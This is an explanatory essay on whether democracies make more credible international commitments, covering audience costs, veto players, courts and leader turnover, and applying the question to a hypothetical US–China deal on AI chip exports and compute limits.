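# Whether democracies make more credible international commitments, and what this implies for a US–China compute deal

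## What makes an international promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect a state to carry out. Governments rely on such commitments when they form alliances, lower tariffs, borrow abroad or give up weapons. Political scientists disagree about whether democracy makes a state's commitments more or less credible. Some think it makes them more credible, because voters punish broken promises, leaders need the legislature's consent, and courts can constrain them. Others doubt this because elections regularly replace the leader who made the promise, and presidents make and unmake agreements on their own. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence because the American presidential election of November 2028 would come soon after any deal between the United States and China over AI chips.

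### The commitment problem

If a firm breaks a contract at home, a court can order it to pay damages, and the state will enforce the order. Governments face no comparable enforcement. The International Court of Justice hears only cases in which both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police. A government weighing an offer therefore has to guess what the other side will want when the promise falls due. Powell (2006) describes a commitment problem in which states may be unable to bind themselves to follow through on an agreement and may also have incentives to renege on it. Both conditions can exist even if a state sincerely intends to comply when it signs.

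The difficulty is clearest when one side must act first. In 2003 Libya agreed to dismantle its nuclear weapons program, and its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, wanted assurances beforehand that the United States would not then try to overthrow him. Dismantling the program would be hard to undo, while the United States and Britain would have to keep choosing restraint year after year. In 2011 their air power helped topple Qaddafi. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, a history of nuclear bargaining, counts this as reneging; Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, say only that it arguably was. Qaddafi had suspected all along that the two governments meant to disarm him and attack anyway, but he still took the deal. Pauly's explanation is that every concession is a bet, so a promise can be worth accepting even if it might be broken.

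Bargains can fail this way even when nobody is lying or misinformed. The political scientist James Fearon showed why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a face-to-face gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise to leave the other alone.

The same logic can be expressed algebraically. Suppose states A and B divide something worth 1, and A's share is $x$. A would win a war with probability $p_f$ if it struck first and $p_s$ if it struck second, and fighting costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. A will leave the division alone only if $x > p_f - c_A$, and B only if $x < p_s + c_B$. If $p_f = 0.7$, $p_s = 0.3$ and each side's cost is 0.1, A must have more than 0.6 but B will accept the division only if A has less than 0.4, so no division survives.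 If the two fought from an even start, each could expect only 0.4, so both would prefer an equal split, but neither can commit to respecting it.

Most broken promises leave the victim able to respond, and that gives promises some force even without a sheriff. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, restate the standard result, which comes from the prisoner's dilemma. A state earns $T$ by cheating a partner who cooperates, $R$ if both cooperate, $P$ if neither does, and $S$ if its partner cheats it, with $T > R > P > S$. If they play once, both cheat. If they play indefinitely, and each will end cooperation for good after a single betrayal, cooperation holds as long as

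$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a weight of one half is enough. But if the temptation jumps to 10 for a single period, the required weight in that period rises to 0.875, and a deal that both sides have kept for years can collapse. Repetition does nothing for the gunslingers, as Fearon notes, since the loser is not around to retaliate. A tariff agreement looks like the repeated game. An agreement about a technology in which a short lead might prove decisive looks more like the gunfight, and people who disagree about AI deals often disagree about how much a lead is worth.

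### Distinctions that arguments about credibility tend to blur

To coerce another state, a state must make a credible threat to act if the target refuses its demand and a credible assurance that it will hold back if the target complies. Thomas Schelling, the economist who founded much of this theory, observed in 1966 that a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only if that person also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so. They tested this by asking Americans to react to an imagined dispute with China. Respondents found China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable when it was described as stronger, and a record of past restraint made the assurances more believable.

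Pauly considers this dilemma especially acute for the United States. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and he defied the demands because he saw no way to earn relief. Much of the best-known theory of democratic credibility began with threats in crises. An American offer to lift export controls is a promise of restraint by a strong state that could reimpose them, so evidence about threats applies only partly.

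Whether others believe a promise is also a separate question from whether the government keeps it. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) defines a reputation as a belief, based on an actor's past behavior, that informs predictions about its future behavior. Such beliefs can be wrong, because a government may break a promise that others trusted or keep one that nobody expected it to keep. Researchers can measure belief with surveys of foreign publics, and conduct with records of honored alliances and repaid debts.

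Conduct is commonly measured by reliability and durability. Reliability is whether a state does what it promised when the promise falls due. Durability is how long an agreement stays in force, even if it is never tested. An alliance that lasts forty years without an attack on any member is durable, but this reveals little about its reliability. A state can also fight for its ally and leave the alliance the following year. In a deal over chip exports, the two would be more closely linked, because the American promise would fall due again with every license application. The agreement could still be durable but unreliable if officials kept it in force and left applications undecided.

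The last distinction is between a leader's credibility and a country's. Robert Jervis asked in 1982 whether governments that watch one president act boldly will expect the same of the next. Renshon and colleagues put versions of this question to survey respondents, first about an abstract conflict between countries A and B, then about a detailed one between the United States and Iran. Respondents thought a country was more likely to stand firm if it had stood firm before than if it had backed down. This gap was large even when a different leader had been in charge. Having the same leader widened it, adding about half as much as the country's record did alone. The leader's effect was larger when respondents learned that the leader had more influence over foreign policy.

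The two experiments tested resolve under threat, not promise-keeping, and the respondents were not officials. Still, their underlying reasoning, that observers should attach a reputation to whoever makes the decisions, applies more generally. It suggests that an agreement resting on one president's authority would gain less credibility from the country's record than one that many decision-makers had approved. McGillivray and Smith give an example of a new leader escaping his predecessor's reputation. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the 1991 Gulf War because it would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in 1999, they quickly offered support, although his son changed little in Jordanian policy.

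### Why democracy might matter, and how researchers measure it

Most observers long thought that democracies make poor partners. In the 1830s, Alexis de Tocqueville doubted that a democracy could stick to a fixed plan in foreign affairs. Through the Cold War, people still worried that leaders who need public support would waver on commitments when the public changed its mind. Scholars in the 1990s argued the opposite. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, argued that the values and institutions of liberal democracies should help them sustain commitments, and supported this with data on how long alliances last. Others argued that leaders who answer to voters have more to lose by breaking a promise.

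Both views assume that leaders follow voters, but they differ over what voters do and partly over when they do it. Both could be right about the same agreement at different times. A president may keep a promise while in office for fear of the voters, and the same voters may then elect a successor who campaigned against it.

To test such claims, researchers have to decide which states count as democracies, and many use regime scores. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Polity IV Project* describes a scale from −10 to +10, based on how countries choose executives, how far institutions constrain those executives, and how open political competition is. It recommends classifying countries that score +6 or higher as democracies, those that score −6 or lower as autocracies, and those in between as "anocracies". V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) asks experts on each country, typically five or more per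 question, to score several hundred features of its politics, and combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1.

Another approach, selectorate theory, focuses on how many supporters a leader must keep to stay in office. This group, called the winning coalition, is large where leaders have to win mass elections and small where the support of a few generals or party officials is enough. McGillivray and Smith use a closely related idea, how hard it is for citizens to remove their leader.

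The choice of measure now matters a good deal for the United States. The country scored 0.75 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025 (plausible range 0.51 to 0.62), and V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) reports that Polity rated the country +10 in 2015 and +5 in 2020. The later score would place it among the anocracies. Pew also notes that some academics dispute such ratings.

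The parts of the US score that fell are more informative than the total. V-Dem's largest drops were in constraints on the executive, the rule of law, individual liberties and free expression, while its indicators of suffrage and elections moved far less (partly because it rescores some of them only in election years). An American president still needs a large coalition of voters, but V-Dem's evidence suggests that the checks that might stop a president from dropping an agreement have weakened. A finding about the average democracy of the past century may therefore fit the United States of 2026 badly.

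A finding that democracies make more credible commitments depends on what the study compares. It may compare democracies with autocracies, pairs of democracies with mixed pairs, or one country with its own past. Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies last longest, but that finding doesn't apply to a mixed pair like the United States and China. Elections and independent courts also can't be the only things that make a promise believable, because American presidents signed nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union, which had neither.

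### The forms an American promise can take

An American president has four main ways to make an agreement with another government, and they differ in how many people must consent. A treaty under Article II of the Constitution needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, needs authorization or approval by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. A sole executive agreement, such as the 1981 accords that freed the American hostages in Iran, binds the country in international law on the president's own constitutional authority. A political commitment, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, does not bind the governments in international law.

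### What a compute deal would contain

A compute deal is a hypothetical bargain in which the United States would relax its export controls on AI chips and China would accept verifiable limits on computing power for AI. The controls ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China or require a license for them. The United States would promise to allow sales of specified chips, and perhaps rental of those chips in data centers abroad, for as long as China complied. China would promise to keep its AI training below an agreed ceiling, disclose where its large stocks of chips are and who runs them, and accept enough verification for Washington to confirm both. The deal could take any of the four legal forms.

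Researchers have worked mainly on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners report their chips and where they are to a central regulator, and update the entry at every sale. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think all of these methods are feasible within about a year. They focus on enforcing export controls but add that the methods could help monitor future agreements. Such tools address American doubts about China but do little for Chinese doubts about the United States, because Beijing would need a reason to expect export licenses to continue and could tell without inspectors if they stopped.

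Versions of the idea differ on whether the United States would limit its own computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the two countries, whose members would all cap the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses). Under a narrower deal, only China would be capped, and the United States would promise only to supply chips. The broader deal adds a second American promise, which would probably be harder to keep because a president would have to hold back American companies and could be tempted to stop doing so whenever a lead looked valuable.

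Who acts first matters in either version. If the deal collapses, China keeps any chips already delivered but cannot recover a year of training it has forgone. Taking small steps in turn would reduce what either side could lose at once, though the final steps would still depend on trust.

The United States and China have no compute deal as of December 2026. They have agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The United States has meanwhile tightened its chip controls, according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

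## The theory that voters punish leaders who break their word

The best-known argument for democratic credibility comes from Fearon (1994). In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, he asked how governments in a crisis can learn whether an opponent is really willing to fight, since a leader who is bluffing also has reason to sound determined. His answer was that leaders confront each other in public and suffer politically at home if they commit to a position and then back down. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. If voters impose it for broken promises as well as empty threats, and elected leaders have more to fear from it than dictators do, democracies should find it easier to make promises that others believe.

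### Fearon's model of a public crisis

Fearon treats a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longer. Two leaders want the same prize, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate, for instance by moving troops or making a public demand. A leader who backs down gives up the prize and also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, stress that these losses are separate. Giving up the prize hurts equally whenever it happens, but a leader incurs the audience cost only after escalating.

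Some invented numbers show how the audience cost can trap a leader. Suppose a war would leave the leader worse off by $c$ than conceding on the first day, and the audience cost grows by $a$ every week. After $t$ weeks the leader would rather fight than back down if

$$a t > c$$

With $c = 4$ and $a = 1$, the leader passes that point after four weeks. An opponent who dreads war just as much, but whose audience cost grows half as fast, takes eight. When the first leader starts to prefer fighting to retreating, the opponent's audience cost is still only about 2, so the opponent does better to concede than to fight. An opponent who foresaw this would concede on the first day.

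In the full model, neither leader knows how willing the other is to fight, so each learns by watching what the other does. A leader who would never fight has good reason to back down early, before retreat becomes more damaging. The longer a leader keeps escalating, the more likely that leader is to be willing to fight. Escalation can also create that willingness, since a leader who thought the prize wasn't worth a war may come to prefer war to a humiliating retreat. If this happens to both sides before either has learned enough about the other, they fight over something that neither would have fought for at the outset.

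In Fearon's model, the publicly known balance of power and interests has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both governments already took it into account when they decided to enter. Who backs down depends instead on their relative audience costs. Fearon expected democracies to back down less often, and to need fewer steps of escalation to make their intentions clear, because their leaders cannot control what voters do to them afterwards.

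However, Fearon offered the link to democracy only as a "plausible working hypothesis", not as a result of his mathematics, as Slantchev (2012) points out in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*. The model also assumes that somebody will punish a leader who backs down, and that the punishment can grow large enough to make war preferable. It leaves out private diplomacy and the possibility that a public threat makes it harder for the other side to give in. Slantchev still thinks the central result is sound, namely that leaders can use audience costs to commit themselves if such costs exist, whatever produces them.

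### From threats to promises

Breaking a promise, like backing down from a threat, means failing to do what one publicly said, so the reasoning about threats seems to apply to promises too, though only loosely. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) lists theories of debt repayment, alliance reliability and compliance with trade agreements that build on this reasoning. Snyder and Borghard note, however, that the theory generally treats threats and promises differently. A crisis usually dominates the news for a few weeks and ends while the leader who started it is still in office, whereas a promise may not have to be kept for years.

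A worked example shows why the delay matters. Suppose that when a promise falls due, the leader can gain something by breaking it, and that this temptation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The leader complies when the temptation is below the audience cost $A$, so

$$\Pr(\text{compliance}) = \frac{A}{10}$$

A leader facing an audience cost of 2 complies 20% of the time, and one facing a cost of 6 complies 60% of the time. If the lower cost represents a ruler with little to fear at home and the higher cost represents an elected leader, the elected leader is three times as likely to comply.

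Now suppose an election brings in a successor who never made the promise, and whom voters would punish less for breaking it. If the successor inherits only a quarter of the original penalty of 6, the penalty is 1.5 and compliance falls to 15%, below the 20% for the ruler who faces a penalty of 2 and is still in office. The successor is less likely to comply than that ruler whenever the successor inherits less than a third of the original penalty.

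Suppose a partner needs the promise kept under both leaders. If the two temptations are independent, the democracy keeps it both times with a probability of 0.6 × 0.15, or 9%, and the autocracy with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A foreign government could therefore sensibly prefer the democracy's promise at signing but trust it less than the autocracy's after the election.

The example makes several strong assumptions. It gives every leader the same range of temptations, although a successor who campaigned against an agreement may gain votes by ending it. It also assumes that leaders know the audience cost exactly and that voters notice and punish every breach. It leaves out retaliation by the partner and resistance from courts or legislatures. The figure of a quarter for the successor is arbitrary, and would be higher if voters cared more about the country's reputation than the leader's.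 The results are sensitive to these assumptions. If voters noticed only half of all breaches, a cost of 6 would deter a leader no more than a guaranteed cost of 3, and compliance would drop from 60% to 30%.

### When an audience would punish

A leader faces an audience cost only if people notice the breach, dislike it, and can remove the leader or at least make removal more likely. The prospect of that cost can reassure a foreign government only if that government can see that the leader would face it.

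Voters' dislike of leaders who break their word is harder to explain than it looks. Fearon reasoned that the ability to commit is so useful in a crisis that citizens would want their leaders to face punishment for backing down. Slantchev objects that citizens who would like to make this threat may have no reason to carry it out. The leader's bluff may have been a sensible gamble, and citizens may be relieved to have avoided a war. If they and the leader want the same things and know the same facts, the leader did what they would have done, and they gain nothing by removing the leader.

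Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, suggests that voters treat a broken commitment as a sign of incompetence. In this model, capable leaders carry out their threats and weak ones make none, so no leader ever backs down. As Slantchev points out, Smith therefore has to assume what voters would conclude about a leader who did. In a more recent model, from *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost*, the citizens' best strategy includes always punishing leaders who start a crisis and then back down, even if the citizens place no value on consistency. Michael Tomz's survey experiments suggest that real people disapprove of empty threats. But voters may welcome a broken promise if they think the agreement was a bad bargain.

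In Slantchev's own explanation, audience costs depend on what citizens can find out. Citizens want to punish a leader for a policy they would have rejected had they known what the leader knew, but the government and the opposition both have political reasons to distort the truth. In Slantchev's model, citizens who have only these two sources cannot impose audience costs in democracies or autocracies, and can do so in mixed regimes only under fairly restrictive conditions. A free press enables citizens in democracies to impose these costs, even if its reporting is noisy and somewhat biased. How well this works depends on how far institutions protect the press from political manipulation, so countries with equally fair elections may differ widely in how credible their leaders can be.

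*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) finds support for this. It estimates audience costs for 125 countries and finds that a free press can raise them strongly. Potter and Baum argued in 2014 that voters also need an opposition strong enough to alert them when a leader breaks a promise. In military disputes from 1965 to 1999, states with many parties met less resistance to their challenges if television ownership was widespread, but television made no such difference for states with few parties. Television ownership is widespread in the United States, but the country has only two large parties, and its V-Dem rating for free expression has dropped. The visibility of the breach also matters. Reporters have a story when a president renounces an agreement in a speech, but they may not have one when officials leave export licenses undecided.

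Leaders can lose office without an election. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, compares removing a leader to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch the stag only by cooperating and anyone who tries alone goes hungry. People who all want a leader gone may stay quiet unless each expects the others to act. Citizens of a democracy solve this problem through free speech and elections. In an autocracy, senior officials can sometimes solve it among themselves, provided the leader does not personally control the secret police and the officials can expect to keep their jobs once the leader is gone.

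Officials in some autocracies can remove their leader. Those who ousted the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB (the secret police) and majorities in the party's leading bodies, and nearly all top officials kept their positions afterward. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, by contrast, once purged seventeen of the twenty-six Politburo members and put relatives in high office. Weeks calls regimes like his personalist and expects their leaders to have little ability to generate audience costs. New democracies should struggle too, because foreigners cannot yet tell whether politicians will obey the new rules. In Weeks's statistical tests, democracies had no significant signaling advantage over most autocracies.

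On these criteria, China's ability to make credible commitments today depends partly on how far Xi Jinping personally controls the security services and senior appointments. In 2018, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco classed China as an autocracy with legal provisions for removing its leader. They estimate that democracies with an international rival have about the same audience costs as autocracies of this kind, possibly because voters give leaders more leeway in disputes with a rival. Their estimates concern military disputes, but they are a reason to doubt that the United States would have the usual democratic advantage in dealing with China.

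Voters also cannot threaten to remove a leader who is leaving anyway. Snyder and Borghard mention that lame ducks, leaders near the end of their final term, may not care about being punished. An American president in a second term cannot run again, so voters' displeasure affects the president mainly through approval ratings and the party's fortunes. *Presidents on the cycle* (2016) extends the point by treating audience costs as varying over the whole electoral calendar.

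### What leaders do in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and concentrated on the cases that seemed most favorable to the theory. They found hardly any sign of such costs. One reason is that leaders avoid committing themselves. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and the Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression at places and by means of its own choosing. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that presidents often forgo public commitments when the stakes are modest, since an appeal to the public can backfire.

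A leader who has made a clear threat can still say that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that it had been wrong to think the Soviet Union was sending fighter aircraft there. Vagueness should be less of a problem for a written agreement, which usually specifies who must do what. But negotiators can write in exceptions, and a president who wants to leave can say just as easily that circumstances have changed.

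The Suez crisis of 1956 is Snyder and Borghard's clearest case. After Egypt nationalized the canal, Britain and France gave it twelve hours to accept their forces along the waterway. They then bombed airfields, landed a small force and stopped within days under American financial pressure. According to the theory, voters should have punished the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, heavily. Yet 53% of Britons approved of his handling of the crisis just after the cease-fire, and although he resigned two months later because of his health, his party enlarged its majority at the next election. This may be because the threat itself was unpopular. In a September poll, 49% opposed sending an ultimatum backed by troops and 34% favored it. The Labour opposition attacked Eden for issuing the ultimatum, and hardly at all for failing to enforce it. Britain did use some force, but Snyder and Borghard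 reply that nobody there claimed the operation had fulfilled the threat.

President Carter suffered politically after the Iran hostage crisis because voters thought his policy was weak, not because he broke his word. By January 1980, three months before he threatened force to free the hostages, 58% of Americans already wanted stronger action, so they would probably have been angry without the threat. This may be the most damaging objection to applying the theory to promises. If voters mainly judge policies on their merits, they will punish a president for abandoning an agreement they like and reward one for abandoning an agreement they dislike.

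The targets of threats did not seem to behave as the theory predicts either. According to an adviser, President Nasser of Egypt was so encouraged by film of a huge antiwar rally in London that he cancelled plans to go into hiding. Democratic politics made Eden's threat less believable. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Khrushchev consulted no experts on the United States and apparently expected President Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections.

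Kennedy's behavior is harder to dismiss. In September he had publicly warned against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned they were there, he told his advisers he should have said the United States didn't care, because now that he had warned against them, doing nothing would increase the risks. Snyder and Borghard accept that he worried about audience costs, but think that worry was secondary. The American public was hawkish before he spoke, and he may have been thinking more of Moscow and the allies than of voters.

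The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders prefer not to tie their hands, and that opponents ignore the commitments they do make. Slantchev largely accepts the first claim but finds it hard to reconcile with the second, because leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments unless breaking them was politically damaging. If it was, opponents would be foolish to ignore them.

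Slantchev also thinks the evidence for the second claim is thin. For the British–Russian crisis of 1878, Trachtenberg relies on a Russian ambassador who advised his government not to let Britain's warlike mood provoke it. That advice is weak evidence of whether the Russian government thought Britain could compromise. Some of Trachtenberg's other evidence supports the theory. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute over Morocco, and his government suffered serious political damage when it accepted a settlement that Germans considered humiliating. Germany was not a democracy, so the episode fits Weeks's argument better than Fearon's working hypothesis.

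### Why costs that work are hard to see

The main reply to both critiques is that leaders who expect voters to punish them for backing down avoid making threats they might not carry out, so historians find few cases of such punishment. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz called audience costs "dark matter" for this reason.

The worked example makes the problem precise. A leader facing an audience cost $A$ breaks the promise with probability $1 - A/10$ and then pays $A$, so the average punishment that an observer would record is

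$$A\left(1 - \frac{A}{10}\right)$$

The average punishment observed is zero when the penalty for breaking a promise is 0, rises to 2.5 when the penalty is 5, and returns to zero when the penalty is 10. An absence of punishment could therefore mean either that the penalty deters no one or that it deters everyone. Compliance would be much higher in the second case, but high compliance can have other causes, such as governments promising only what they already intend to do (a selection effect).

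Snyder and Borghard think this defense goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, as at Suez, and researchers can study what happened to them afterwards. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, answer that case studies are poorly suited to events that did not happen and motives that nobody wrote down. A leader who planned to use public anger as a bargaining tool would have good reason to hide the plan, since people who knew of it might not react as intended. But Gartzke and Lupu also doubt that the public knows enough about foreign policy, and they concede that the difficulty of testing the theory is a fair point against it.

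Some researchers have tried to estimate the hidden costs indirectly. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco modeled repeated disputes and looked for the audience costs that best reproduced how often each country started disputes, stood firm or backed down. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* uses a related method to estimate both the costs leaders paid and those they avoided. It finds larger costs for democratic leaders, and Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco's estimates also tend to be higher in more democratic countries. Both methods, however, assume that leaders anticipate punishment roughly as the theory describes. They can show how large audience costs would have to be to explain the record, but they are weaker evidence that fear of punishment, rather than something else about democracies, produced it.

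## The theory of legislatures, courts and changes of government

Democracies might also keep their promises because their leaders often cannot change policy alone. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. A US president who wants to repeal a law, for example, normally needs the House and the Senate to agree. If Congress has written a promise to a foreign government into law, a later president needs the same consent to withdraw it, even if voters neither notice nor care. But each veto player also makes it harder to give the promise, and frustrated leaders may look for ways to act alone.

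### How veto players hold a policy in place

Suppose the law on how freely companies may trade some good is scored from 0 (a complete ban) to 10 (no restriction), and it now stands at 5. Three veto players would prefer 2, 4 and 6, and each is worse off the further the law is from their ideal. The players at 2 and 4 would refuse to raise it and the player at 6 would refuse to lower it, so the law stays at 5, although none of them would have chosen that number. If a single official whose ideal is 2 controlled the policy instead, that official would move it to 2 on taking office.

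At least one of the three players will veto any change to a law between 2 and 6, but all of them would agree to move a law from 8 to 6. An election can remove this protection without changing the number of veto players. If it replaces the player at 6 with someone whose ideal is 3, all three will prefer a law at 4 to the existing one at 5, and they will lower it. A foreign partner therefore needs at least one veto player who wants to keep the concession and is likely to survive the next election.

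For the same reason, counting institutions can be misleading. In *Vetoing Co-operation*, Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007) count veto players by both who shares power and how far they disagree. By their measure, US policy is more constrained when different parties control the presidency and Congress. If one disciplined party wins everything and all three players end up at 2, the law moves to 2 almost as easily as it would under a single official.

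Whether veto players protect an agreement also depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. The example assumes that a law continues until somebody changes it. If the law at 5 instead expires after five years and trade then reverts to 2, the player at 2 can end the concession by refusing to renew the law, and the other two can do nothing about it. Similarly, if the law bans exports except under license, anyone who can hold up a license can hold up the promised exports.

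### Why a legislature might make a promise more believable

The political scientist Peter Cowhey applied this kind of reasoning to great powers in 1993, using the United States and Japan as cases. According to Wikisum's *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitments*, a set of study notes on the article, great powers have the same difficulty as medieval monarchs, who had trouble borrowing because lenders knew that no court could make them repay. A great power may likewise gain from international institutions, but it can always break its commitments to them. Cowhey argued that domestic institutions can partly make up for the lack of an outside enforcer. Divided power makes it hard for a later government to reverse a commitment, and open politics lets foreigners see a reversal coming.

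One objection, from Wikisum, is that whatever makes other states accept commitments from the Soviet Union or China should also work for the United States. Fear of retaliation is one possible reason, but divided power could still add credibility where retaliation would come too late or do too little.

Lisa Martin argued more broadly in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that regular legislative involvement makes a state's promises more credible, and that other states will cooperate more with it as a result. This contradicts the view, which many people assume, that a president negotiates more effectively when the legislature stays out of the way. A president who bypasses the legislature may sign something that legislators later refuse to fund or put into law. If legislators take part from the start, foreign negotiators can learn what they will support.

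Martin's argument is therefore partly about information. A foreign government learns something from a legislature's approval because the legislature could have refused. Even if the legislature couldn't stop a later withdrawal, its approval would reassure a partner somewhat by showing that the agreement had support beyond the president's own circle. How long that reassurance lasts depends on how long the legislators who supported the agreement, or others who think like them, stay in office.

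### How the same players can stop a deal

Suppose now that the law is at 2 and a foreign government wants it at 5. The players at 4 and 6 would welcome the change, but the player at 2 would refuse. Veto players make restrictions as hard to remove as concessions. If Congress banned chip exports by law, a president who wanted to trade the ban away would face the same obstacles as one who wanted to break a promise Congress had written into law.

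A move from 2 to 5 would leave the first player, at 2, 3 points worse off, so the foreign government could win unanimous consent by offering that player something worth more than 3 in return. Once the foreign government had delivered something it could not take back, the first player would want to return to the old law, but the players at 4 and 6 would block this because both are better off at 5. A single official at 2, with no one to block the change, would accept the offer and then restore the restriction. Veto players are therefore most valuable to a partner who has to act first, as Libya did when it gave up its nuclear program.

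Mansfield and colleagues model two chief executives negotiating over trade, with a domestic veto player who accepts or rejects the result. Suppose that, on the same scale, the foreign executive prefers 9, the home president 6 and the legislature 4. If the law is at 5, both executives would like to move it to 6, but the legislature would rather keep it at 5, so nothing changes. If the law is at 3, the legislature will accept anything up to 5, and the executives get a weaker deal than they wanted. A second chamber that prefers 2 would block that deal too.

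A legislature that preferred 8 would make no difference, because the president would then be the one limiting the agreement. In this model, adding a veto player never makes agreement more likely and often makes it less likely. Allowing side payments does not change this result, since the executives can offer no more than they gain. Mansfield and colleagues also simulated 500 countries, each with one to six veto players and randomly chosen preferences, and paired every country with every other. Pairs with more veto players still cooperated less.

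They then tested the argument on preferential trade agreements, in which members give one another better access to their markets. Their data cover 194 countries from 1950 to 1999, and about 0.7% of pairs of countries formed an agreement in an average year. The measure of veto players, devised by the economist Witold Henisz, runs from 0 to 1, and the average country scored about 0.18. Raising one country from the average to the highest score in the sample, about 0.7, cut the predicted chance of an agreement by more than half, and raising both cut it by more than three quarters.

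Democracy itself had the opposite effect. With veto players and other factors held constant, the estimates imply that moving one country from the bottom to the top of the Polity scale multiplied the odds of an agreement by 2.2 to 2.7. Something about democracy, perhaps elections, seems to encourage trade agreements, while the divided power that often accompanies it makes them rarer. A study that only compared democracies with autocracies would mix the two effects.

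The test covers only the signing of agreements. Mansfield and colleagues deliberately left out how long agreements last, and their model has no stage at which either side can renege. The model therefore omits the benefit that Martin emphasizes, which is that a partner may offer more for a promise it expects to last. Even if agreements approved by many veto players did last longer, the reason would be unclear. The veto players might have made the agreements hard to leave, or they might have rejected the deals that were likely to fail (a selection effect).

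Veto players can also approve a deal but change its terms. *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements* (Elsig and Allee 2017) examined more than a dozen design features of postwar trade agreements and found that veto players systematically influenced which provisions were included. A deal that a demanding legislature approves may therefore last partly because it requires less. A compute deal might, for example, allow sales of older chips only, which Congress would accept more easily but which would give China less reason to limit its own computing power.

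### Courts and people who can sue

An independent court can hold a government to a promise even when the president, Congress and most voters would like to break it. Suppose a treaty fixes the tariff on imported steel at 5%, this rate becomes part of domestic law, and customs officials then start charging 20%. An importer will see the breach on the first bill and has good reason to sue. If the importer wins, the government has to refund the overcharge. This can happen without the exporting country threatening anyone or voters following the case.

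Courts are a useful supplement to audience costs because the person harmed by a breach usually notices it, whereas audience costs depend on the public noticing. Transparency also helps, since published rules and open hearings let foreign governments and companies compare what officials do with what the agreement requires. But courts can enforce a promise only if it is part of domestic law, somebody has the right to sue over it, judges are free to rule against the government, and the government obeys.

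Export licensing is a poor fit for this mechanism. As Congress passed it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. A chipmaker whose license never arrives would notice at once but have few grounds to sue. A new law could give companies the right to sue as part of a compute deal, though presidents of both parties would probably resist letting judges decide which technology China may buy.

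A more basic limit is that domestic courts enforce domestic law, which may contradict the promise to the foreign government. If Congress passes a law that clearly conflicts with an earlier treaty, American judges apply the newer law, and their independence makes the breach more certain. Companies and citizens can also sue to stop a government from keeping its word. For instance, an American data center owner might challenge the inspections an agreement required on constitutional grounds, and a court that took those rights seriously might rule in the owner's favor. The rule of law makes a government's behavior more predictable, but it helps the foreign partner only if the law requires the government to keep its promise.

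### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Foreign governments can also give voters a reason to care about a broken promise. McGillivray and Smith used the example of King Hussein of Jordan to show how a new leader can escape a predecessor's reputation. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, they build on this by assuming that partners refuse to cooperate with any leader they catch cheating, but only while that leader is in office. Citizens can then recover the benefits of cooperation by replacing the leader, and they will do so if losing those benefits would harm them more than replacing the leader would.

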